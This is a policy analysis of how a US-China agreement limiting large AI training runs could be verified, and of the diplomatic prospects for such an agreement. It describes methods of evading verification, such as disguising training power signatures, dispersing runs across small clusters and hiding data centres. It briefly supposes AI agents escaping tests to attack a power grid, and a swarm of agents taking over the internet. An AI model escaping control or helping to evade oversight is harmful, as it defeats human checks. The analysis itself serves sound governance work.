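Neither the United States nor China is likely to stop large training runs based only on the other's promise, so each would want verification. If they had access to each other's data centres, the two countries could probably verify a limit on the largest training runs with existing methods. Limits on smaller runs, research and the use of finished models would be much harder to verify.

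### What inspectors would have to detect

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the computing that a country declares from any that it hides. Suppose China declares that a data centre only runs existing models for customers. Inspectors would have to confirm that its chips did this work, that the models met the agreement's rules, and that no chips at the site were doing anything else. They would also want to know that China had declared all its other large data centres. A government that meant to cheat would exploit the weakest of these checks, so thorough inspections of declared sites achieve little if it can easily keep a secret one.

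Forbidden research may leave even less evidence, as MIRI's drafters acknowledge.

Most proposals start with computing hardware. People can copy data and algorithms in seconds and carry them across a border on a drive, whereas AI chips are physical objects that use a lot of electricity and that few companies can make. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors and that three companies make the high-bandwidth memory AI chips need. Only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

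### How many chips a training run needs

An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second at the precision commonly used for training. In practice some of that capacity is unused, so suppose the chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. At that rate, it would perform about 3.5 × 10^21 operations in 100 days (8.64 million seconds). A run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's SB 53, would take about 29,000 chips for 100 days. A run of 10^24, the most that MIRI's draft treaty would normally allow, would take about 290 chips for the same period.

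These numbers shrink as researchers find more efficient training methods. The table assumes that the compute needed to match a given model falls by two-thirds each year, the historical average that MIRI's drafters cite.

| Years later | Chips needed to match a model that first took 10^26 operations | Chips needed to match a model that first took 10^24 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29,000 | 290 |
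| 1 | 9,600 | 96 |
| 2 | 3,200 | 32 |
| 3 | 1,100 | 11 |
| 4 | 360 | 4 |

A fixed limit of 10^26 operations would be no harder to check after four years, since exceeding it in 100 days would still take 29,000 chips of the same kind. But by then developers could build much more capable models within the limit. To keep developers from building the models it originally ruled out, governments would have to cut the limit by two-thirds every year, and inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller clusters. After three years, a model that once took 290 chips would need only 11, fewer than the 16 that MIRI's draft would let anyone keep without registering them.

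A single advance can also sharply reduce the compute needed. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut it to about a seventh. MIRI's proposed limit on compute would therefore work only as long as its ban on research held, and the ban is harder to verify than the limit.

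### Registering chips

Under MIRI's draft, each country would have 120 days to submit a register of every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. The register would list the chips' location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers. The country would update it at least every 90 days. Owners could not move chips without 14 days' notice and approval. Broken chips would count as working until officials had certified their destruction. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to a declared data centre.

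Registering chips would mainly detect those that went missing in transit. It would reveal how much computing power a country has and where, which its armed forces may prefer to keep secret, but nothing about the AI models.

Governments could start tracking new chips fairly soon because so few factories make them. Finding existing chips would be harder. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from Epoch AI, which had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, but had identified the facilities housing only 15% of them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to leave about a million chips unaccounted for. If these were all comparable to H100s, they would be enough for more than 30 runs of 29,000 chips each, though one government or company is unlikely to hold them all.

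Chips could also report their own location. Two American bills introduced in May 2025, both called the Chip Security Act, would require this of export-controlled chips. An analysis from Fudan University in China warns that American regulators could then trace the servers of research institutions in Europe and Asia. China might find it easier to accept a register that both it and the United States could read.

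### Satellites and electricity

A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. The cooling units of a data centre with 1,000 chips look like those of a hospital or a supermarket. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a test in which software examining satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all of those below. Satellites reveal few of a country's secrets and don't need its permission. They could help to check a limit of 10^26 operations at first, but within a year, training an equally capable model would take slightly fewer chips than satellites can reliably detect.

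Electricity companies may be able to find much smaller sites. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates that 16 H100s and their cooling would use about 26 kilowatts, roughly as much as 20 American homes. They would also run day and night, whereas most businesses use much less power after closing. Parshall finds that a cluster with its own meter would usually stand out.

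Utilities have dealt with a similar problem. By the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year, at sites that Parshall estimates used 20 to 40 kilowatts each. The utility compared readings from different levels of the grid to find where power was going missing, and cut the thefts by more than 80%.

This method needs access to customers' or utilities' data, which raises privacy concerns, and it misses sites that generate their own power off the grid. It works best for a government policing its own companies, because a government hiding its own project might also control the meter readings.

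### Inspectors and meters inside data centres

Under MIRI's draft treaty, inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and sensors would monitor declared data centres continuously. If inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off, and inspectors would check that they stayed off. The treaty's Executive Council could call for an inspection of a suspected secret site unless the United States or China vetoed it. The host country would then have 24 hours to let inspectors in.

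Governments know how to monitor facilities on site. The International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities worldwide, and the United States keeps two resident inspectors at each of its commercial nuclear power plants. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that physical access can often substitute for technical methods that are not yet feasible.

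Inspections would make it harder to keep secrets. The draft forbids inspectors from taking away data or storage devices, and it allows more automated checks and less foreign access at sensitive sites. But inspectors who approve a training run have to examine its code, and they can remember how it works.

A power meter would reveal much less. During training, chips alternate about once a second between calculating and exchanging results, which gives the data centre's power use a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested whether a meter outside the operator's control could detect this rhythm. In simulations, a meter taking at least two readings a second detected 96% or more of training runs that the operator had not tried to disguise, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

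Kimpson and colleagues also tried eight ways of disguising the rhythm. The most effective hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but a full day of monitoring still caught at least 87% of the runs. In small training tests, an operator using this disguise needed roughly two to four times as much compute to get an equally good model.

In April, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) noted that no published research gave a false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use, a gap that the study by Kimpson and colleagues helps to fill. But the study had no measurements from a real data centre, and other computing work with a similar pattern of power use can trigger false alarms. Power readings also cannot show whether a training run is permitted.

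### Checking records by repeating the work

To learn what a company trained, inspectors could repeat small parts of the run. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, and Baker and colleagues describe methods that could be combined as follows:

1. The operator regularly saves the model, its code and its training data. It gives inspectors a short digital fingerprint of each file, which does not reveal the contents but would no longer match if anyone changed them.
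2. Inspectors later choose a few stretches of the run at random. The operator sends the saved files to a neutral data centre that both countries have built and examined.
3. Computers there check the files against the fingerprints, repeat the chosen stretches and compare the results with the operator's next saved version.
4. Inspectors add up all the work the operator has declared and compare it with the total that power meters suggest. A large difference may mean that the chips were also doing something else.

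This would catch an operator who trained one model and declared another. In principle, no foreign official would see the model or the data. But the neutral data centre would handle some of the most valuable files in the world, so every intelligence agency would have a reason to break into it.

No such centre exists yet. Baker and colleagues list other unsolved problems, including how to recognise code and data that an operator has designed to pass a partial check. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (June 2026) proposes simplifying the first step by recording everything that passes between a data centre's clusters and the outside world, so that inspectors would need to secure one connection instead of every server. It does not address undeclared data centres.

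### Controls built into chips

Some AI chips already have a feature called confidential computing, which protects data during processing and can prove to outsiders what software a chip is running. Baker and colleagues think such features could eventually show inspectors more than any other method, without exposing the data. But the features still have security weaknesses, and owners might have to replace many older chips.

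MIRI's drafters expect developing controls that could withstand tampering by a capable government to take two to five years. Manufacturers would then have to build them into new chips or add them to old ones. The two countries would also have to trust whoever made the chips. Harack and colleagues point out that nobody can verify the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it, so China could not be certain that an American design had no hidden functions.

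Harack and colleagues see more promise in devices attached to the network cables between chips. These devices need less advanced manufacturing, so the two countries could build or examine them together, perhaps after only several months of focused work. The researchers add that the difficulty and cost of large-scale use are still unknown.

### Interviews and whistleblowers

Governments could begin interviewing staff and rewarding whistleblowers without any new technology. MIRI's draft would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families and cancel any contract that stopped them from reporting a violation. It also allows interviews with researchers, and someone from the researcher's own government could sit in.

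People can reveal violations that no sensor would detect, including forbidden research, but they can also reveal secrets unrelated to the agreement. According to Baker and colleagues, it is unclear how well methods that rely on people would work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. A secret data centre needs builders, suppliers and technicians, any of whom might talk, but a research project might involve only a few committed people. Harack and colleagues would therefore use these methods to support an agreement, not as its main safeguard.

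### Dispersed training and secret sites

In ordinary training, thousands of chips in one place exchange results constantly. Newer methods let groups of chips share updates less often, so the groups can be far apart. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, modelled this for MIRI and found that a well-funded developer could exceed the cap in MIRI's own draft with clusters too small to need registering. Training this way would cost more than training in one place and become less efficient as the number of sites grew. Rahman recommends limiting the memory as well as the speed of unregistered clusters, and relying more on chip tracking, financial records and whistleblowers.

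Parshall suggests random inspections. Suppose someone in the United States has spread a run of 10^26 operations over 131 small clusters, hidden among 235,000 businesses that use enough electricity to mask a cluster. After n random visits, the chance that inspectors have missed every cluster is about e^(−131n/235,000). This falls to 5% after about 5,400 visits, or 2,700 a year for two years, compared with the roughly 30,000 visits that American workplace safety inspectors make each year.

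Smaller violations are harder to catch this way because they involve fewer sites. Parshall estimates that catching a run of 10^25 operations would require about 24,000 visits a year, and MIRI's cap is lower still, at 10^24. The estimates also assume that inspectors always find the chips when they visit the right building.

A government could instead hide one large site. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would be difficult with 100,000 H100s, but they cannot rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000. They consider hidden sites the weakest point of any agreement based on hardware, because the other checks depend much less on the size of the cluster. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether underwater sites could train large models and whether their heat, sound or appearance would reveal them.

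### Progress without a large training run

Developers can make a finished model more useful by training it further or by letting it use more compute on each answer. MIRI's draft would also cap further training, but a limit on training does not cover the second method. Inspectors would have to monitor how people use existing models, which is more intrusive. MIRI hopes to avoid the need for such monitoring by acting early, and warns that it could become impossible once models are much more capable.

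The same difficulty affects Amodei's proposed 60- to 90-day wait before a new model can help build its successors. Inspectors would have to know what the model was doing inside the company every day. Embedded evaluators might find this out, but an agreement between the United States and China would probably require giving foreigners similar access. Baker and colleagues think inspectors could also check how models were used by rerunning samples of recorded work, at least where thousands of chips were involved.

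Research that needs few chips is even harder to control. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes that inspectors review the code and data of training runs on monitored clusters for signs of banned methods. Someone who secretly developed a better method might need those clusters to take full advantage of it, and inspectors could then notice. They would miss a violator who also had enough secret chips for the final training run.

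### Which limits governments could check

The choice of limit matters as much as the method. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposals that would ban training above limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. At the rate assumed earlier, breaking the highest limit in 100 days would take 290,000 chips, a thousand times as many as breaking the lowest. The table's judgements about data-centre rules and weapons come from Harack and colleagues, and the others follow from the evidence above.

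| Limit | Can governments check it now? | What would still be needed |
|---|---|---|
| No training above 10^27 operations | Probably, with access to data centres | More assurance about secret sites |
| No training above 10^24 operations | Only in part | Reliable ways to find a few hundred chips |
| Detailed rules on how data centres train and run models | No | Up to five years of serious work on meters, records and a neutral data centre |
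| A wait before new models can do AI research | Only with extensive access inside companies | A way to tell research from other uses of a model |
| No research on better training methods | Only in part, mainly through people | A way to find small projects, which may not exist |
| Rules for AI-enabled weapons | Hardly at all | Harack and colleagues expect only limited progress in five years |

Experts disagree about how much governments could verify today. Koopmanschap and Barten consider existing methods technically sufficient for data centres that inspectors can enter, because officials can always cut the power if they are unsure. Harack and colleagues judge that governments cannot yet verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing. These researchers assume that armed forces and intelligence agencies will be among the users, so an acceptable verification system has to protect secrets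 and let the chips keep working. The two views are compatible if governments will accept intrusive inspections and some idle chips until better methods are ready.

No system would catch every violation, and how reliable it has to be depends on what a cheat hopes to gain. Parshall uses a standard result from research on inspections, in which a rational government cheats only if its chance of being caught is below

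gain / (gain + penalty)

If the gain from an undetected violation equals the penalty for a detected one, a 50% chance of detection is enough to deter cheating. If the gain is 19 times the penalty, the chance must be at least 95%. Even very good verification might therefore not deter leaders who thought they could control a superintelligence, while much weaker checks might deter leaders who feared losing control of it.

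## Would the United States and China agree?

Better inspection methods will help only if the United States and China want an agreement. In 2026 the two governments agreed to discuss AI and to warn each other about incidents. Neither has publicly offered to limit what its own developers train, and American officials have announced some understandings that do not appear in Chinese accounts of the same meetings.

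### What the two governments have agreed

Official talks on AI restarted in 2026 after a two-year break. The previous round, in May 2024, led Presidents Biden and Xi to agree in November 2024 that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons. When President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to start a new dialogue, according to the newsletter aisafetychina, in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wanted the talks to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, such as terrorist groups. The Chinese foreign ministry's announcement did not describe what the talks would cover.

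After Xi's visit to Washington in September, each government published its own list of outcomes. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes from both lists, which describe the AI dialogue and the incident channel in almost the same words. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House added that both countries had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but China's list uses "AI" throughout. Xinhua also reports that the two militaries plan a memorandum on crisis communication, though not one specifically about AI.

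The channel still lacked practical details two months later. Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for "evaluating and testing advanced models" before release, as quoted in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, no public statement had explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

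Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen. Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety and for AI to stay under human control, according to the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), which does not mention the incident channel or any new agreement on AI. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). No written statement released after the talks contained this agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

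Neither government has explained how the agreement would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). What it would require depends largely on what counts as a human taking part in a decision. A commander who approves every target takes part, but so, arguably, does one who launches a swarm of drones and lets software choose the targets.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
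|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear weapons, November 2024 | Agreed | Agreed |
| AI dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | Agreed | Agreed |
| Calling AI "super intelligence", September 2026 | Agreed, according to the White House | The official list uses "AI" |
| Joint guardrails for AI, November 2026 | Trump said some were needed, without details | Not in Xinhua's account of the meeting |
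| Humans in military decisions, November 2026 | Agreed, according to Bessent | Not in Xinhua's account of the meeting |

China may still have agreed to the last two items in private, since official summaries leave things out. But if only one side has announced a promise, the other can easily deny it, and an American company or general could not tell from the promise what to do differently.

### The evidence that China wants limits

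MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects Chinese statements in favour of cooperation. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi said that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned in January 2025 against "reckless competition among countries". In 2023 China's ambassador to the UN told the Security Council that humanity needed "the ability to press the stop button at critical moments".

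Over three years, senior officials have therefore repeatedly named the danger that most worries MIRI. But the ambassador wanted people to be able to stop AI, and did not ask anyone to stop developing it. None of the official statements in the collection proposes a cap on training or offers to admit foreign inspectors.

The strongest statements come from scientists. Andrew Yao, who helps lead China's AI safety institute, has called for attention to "existential risks", and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments. Chinese and Western scientists also agreed on red lines at a meeting in Beijing, including one against AI that helps build weapons of mass destruction. Senior Chinese officials reacted enthusiastically, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. The Chinese scientists have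 access to their government but cannot commit it to anything.

China also gives up relatively little by calling for restraint while it has far less computing power than the United States. The same cap on training runs in both countries would restrict the United States more. China's support for such a cap would therefore be weaker evidence of its intentions than a willingness to let inspectors into its data centres.

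### Development goals and distrust

MIRI dates China's willingness to cooperate to 2017, citing that year's national AI plan. The same plan aimed to make China the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. In August 2025 the Chinese government added adoption targets, including the use of AI agents and AI-equipped devices across more than 70% of the country by 2027.

These goals conflict less with a limit on development than they seem to. Factories and hospitals can adopt existing models, which even MIRI's draft treaty would allow. The goal of leading the world is harder to reconcile with a limit, especially one that took effect while American companies were still ahead.

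Distrust may be a bigger obstacle. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, one of the experts in aisafetychina's survey of Chinese opinion, supports exchanges on incidents and testing. But Cai writes that China would not accept "being folded passively" into risk assessments or compliance rules that the United States alone had defined. Cai also warns against using AI security as an excuse to restrict open-source models and scientific exchange.

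Recent events have fed this suspicion. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University lists several in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026). Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions on Chinese AI companies, and China's commerce ministry accused the United States of double standards and "AI hegemonism". A Chinese government database reported a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba then banned its staff from using the model. Xiao advised both countries to avoid new restrictions on technology just before their talks. The United States nevertheless tightened its chip controls shortly before the Shenzhen meeting, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

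Xiao also criticises Beijing for not publishing an agenda or specific objectives for the dialogue. Without them, American negotiators cannot easily tell whether Chinese leaders want limits on powerful models, relief from chip controls, or equal status in writing the rules. Chinese leaders may want all three, in which case they would have to decide which to trade for the others.

### American reluctance

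The American government has opposed international limits more openly. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump said at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation that could constrain AI. In ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), Sarah Kreps of Cornell University argues that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also see AI as vital to their competition, which "makes it very difficult to take aggressive action together".

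Under the US Constitution, a president who changed course would still need two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty. In 1999 the Senate rejected a treaty President Clinton had signed that would have banned all nuclear tests. A president can make a less formal agreement without the Senate, but the next president can abandon it just as easily, as Trump did in 2018 with the Iran nuclear deal. Chinese leaders would therefore have reason to question how long a US commitment would last.

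### What the wider efforts require

The United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first international AI forum to bring together all 193 member states. The dialogue is for discussion and places no obligations on any country. In the consultations beforehand, governments ranked building their own AI capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Many governments are apparently more worried about missing out on AI than about losing control of it.

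The UN's scientific panel presented its first report at the meeting. Its chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. The panel has a three-year mandate, but the dialogue's covers only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

On 23 November Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to create a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera (2026) reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. He cannot require them to do so, and the United States and China can each veto any attempt to impose a framework through the Security Council. His term ends in December 2026, so his successor will have to pursue the idea.

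The United States and China did not sign the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November. Google and Meta did not. The signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents. They also promised outside testing "where appropriate", so a company can comply by deciding that such testing is not appropriate for its model. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that the text sets no deadlines or common risk limits.

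China has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and by July 2026, 29 countries had signed the agreement to establish it. Its headquarters will probably be in Shanghai. Chinese officials describe it as a platform for cooperation on innovation, and Tanner and colleagues mention no limits that members would have to accept. The United States leads a separate group, Pax Silica, which has 24 signatories and aims to secure supplies of chips and minerals. If countries come to see joining one group as rejecting the other, the two groups could make it harder to agree on common safety rules.

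### Whether middle powers can act alone

Some governments outside the United States and China can restrict AI developers' access to chips or customers. Companies in the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea dominate the supply chain for AI chips. The European Union has a market that few developers want to lose, and can already fine those that break its rules. Together, these governments could require outside tests before anyone sold a frontier model to their citizens, and refuse to supply chips or equipment to developers that kept their most advanced models secret.

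The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines offers some encouragement. Canada and other middle powers led the negotiations, and more than 160 countries joined, although the United States, Russia and China did not. Use and trade of the weapons fell sharply, even among some countries outside the treaty. But in 2025, five European states that border Russia gave notice that they were leaving because they thought they might need mines to defend themselves. Fear of falling behind in AI could break up a coalition in the same way.

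Middle powers would also find it hard to use their control over chip supplies against Washington. Dutch chip-making machines contain American parts, and Taiwan and South Korea depend on the United States for their defence. Even if middle powers could block new chips, American and Chinese companies could train dangerous models on the chips they already have.

Chinese experts disagree about how much other countries matter. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a Beijing think tank, argues that only China and the United States have the resources to bring about an effective framework. Cai argues that a closed club of technological powers would be unacceptable and that developing countries must be included.

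Middle powers can do most by preparing for an agreement that the United States and China might later join. One of these countries could host the neutral data centre that verification researchers have proposed, or run trials of power meters in its own facilities. Britain's AI Security Institute already tests frontier models. Such work needs no permission from Beijing, and an American president who wanted a deal after a serious accident could use the results.

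### Lessons from earlier agreements

Rivals have agreed to restrain dangerous technologies before. In October 1962 the Cuban missile crisis brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war. They set up a hotline the following June, and in August signed a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections.

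In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union made their first agreement to limit long-range missiles. It restricted the number of launchers, which satellites could count to verify compliance. Both countries then fitted more warheads to each missile. AI companies could likewise respond to a cap on training compute by finding methods that get more capability from each operation.

China has declined to join nuclear arms talks with the United States and Russia on the grounds that its arsenal is much smaller. It would probably reject a freeze on each country's stock of AI chips for the same reason, because the freeze would preserve the American advantage. An equal cap on the size of training runs would be easier for China to accept and harder for the United States.

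The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 shows how a ban can fail without inspections. President Nixon had already given up the American programme, partly because biological weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly expanded its own programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Inspectors would have struggled to distinguish weapons work from medical research, since both can use the same equipment. Inspectors of AI companies would face a similar problem, because a company may use the same chips and researchers for permitted and forbidden work.

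The Montreal Protocol of 1987 worked much better. It required countries to cut their production and use of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. A few large companies made most of these chemicals and could develop substitutes. Members restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and gave poorer countries more time to comply and, later, money. The first cuts were modest, and governments tightened them as substitutes improved. Scientists could also detect violations by measuring gases in the air. In 2018 they reported rising emissions of a banned gas, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell.

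| Condition | Nuclear arms control | Biological weapons | Ozone layer | Limits on advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared fear | Strong after 1962 | Moderate | Grew after the discovery of the ozone hole in 1985 | Strong among many scientists, uneven among leaders |
| Few actors | Two superpowers | Many countries capable | A few large producers | Few at the frontier, with others months behind |
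| Checkable limits | Yes, for missiles and launchers | No | Yes | Only for the largest training runs |
| Substitutes | Each side kept enough weapons to deter the other | Nuclear and conventional weapons | New chemicals | Existing and specialised AI, for some uses |

AI most resembles nuclear weapons in having few leading powers, and biological weapons in how easily a country could hide forbidden work. It lacks the best feature of the ozone treaty, which was that industry could sell substitutes for the banned chemicals. A company that gave up more capable general-purpose models could still sell specialised systems, but these probably wouldn't be a full replacement.

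How much the two governments fear advanced AI may matter most, because it is the condition that could change fastest. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty ten months after the Cuban missile crisis frightened the leaders of both countries. The OpenAI-Hugging Face incident alarmed many AI researchers and executives, but it hurt nobody and did not threaten either government.

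Governments could also draw on years of preparation when the nuclear treaties became possible. Scientists from both sides of the Cold War began meeting in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, in 1957, and their conferences influenced several treaties, including the test ban, according to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. American and Chinese participants had held 11 rounds of unofficial talks on AI and national security by January 2025. They found early on that they lacked shared definitions of key terms, so they wrote a glossary together, Brookings (2025) reports. Official negotiators could use the glossary to define an "incident".

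### Hotlines, nuclear control and limits on development

An incident channel could be useful even if it never led to a treaty. Suppose a swarm of AI agents escaped from an American company's tests and attacked a Chinese power grid. Chinese leaders would have to decide, perhaps within hours, whether the US government had ordered the attack. A prompt, credible warning might keep them from mistaking the accident for a deliberate US attack and retaliating. Xiao worries about this kind of mistake and suggests starting with designated emergency contacts in each country's agencies.

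The two countries have some experience of such arrangements. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, model their proposal on the agreement under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea. They argue that this kind of dialogue can last if meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides see a benefit. But China cancelled the maritime talks in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until 2024. In February 2023 China's defence minister also declined a call from his American counterpart after a US fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. A channel is most likely to fail during a political crisis, when the two governments would need it most.

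Keeping nuclear weapons under human control was an easier promise to make, because neither government is known to have wanted AI to decide on a launch. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University proposes building on that promise by bringing in Britain, France and Russia and working out detailed rules. Sun considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic, so the rules would have to specify which tasks AI could do, such as sorting satellite images, and which it could not.

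A limit on development would require much more. Each government would have to hold back companies that it regards as national assets, admit foreigners to sensitive sites, and trust that the other had no secret project. A working hotline would show that officials can exchange information, but not that their leaders would accept these demands. Most of the foreign policy experts surveyed in 2026 did not expect common enforceable rules by 2035.

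Small steps might still lead to larger ones, but they could take too long. Nine years passed between the 1963 hotline and the first agreement to limit missiles. If Amodei is roughly right that a swarm of agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months, the two countries must prepare each step before finishing the one before it. A joint technical group, which Xiao also proposes, could work on testing and verification while diplomats settle how to use the incident channel.

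### Signs that either government is serious

Speeches about human control do little to distinguish a government that would accept limits from one that would like its rival to accept them. The following acts would be more informative, starting with the cheapest:

- Both governments name the offices that run the incident channel, publish what they will report and test the line.
- Both publish the same wording on human control of military AI and put it into orders to their own armed forces.
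- One government warns the other about an embarrassing incident at one of its own companies before the press finds out.
- The AI dialogue meets on schedule despite new sanctions or a dispute over Taiwan.
- Each country lets engineers from the other test monitoring equipment at a civilian data centre.
- Each requires its own developers to report large training runs, and delays a run that breaks a shared limit.

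The United States will have an early chance to act on military AI. Tanner and colleagues report that in June Trump ordered the defence department to update its directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days. If the new version sets out when a person must approve the use of force, and China publishes a similar rule, the Shenzhen agreement, as Bessent described it, will have a practical effect.

Either government could require reports on training runs without the other's consent and without changing its position on global rules, which China calls for and the United States opposes. Inspections would be harder to agree on, because China would have to open data centres that it might prefer to keep secret and would probably ask for relief from American chip controls in return. If either government publicly offered that exchange, it would be much stronger evidence of a wish for limits than anything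 they announced in 2026.
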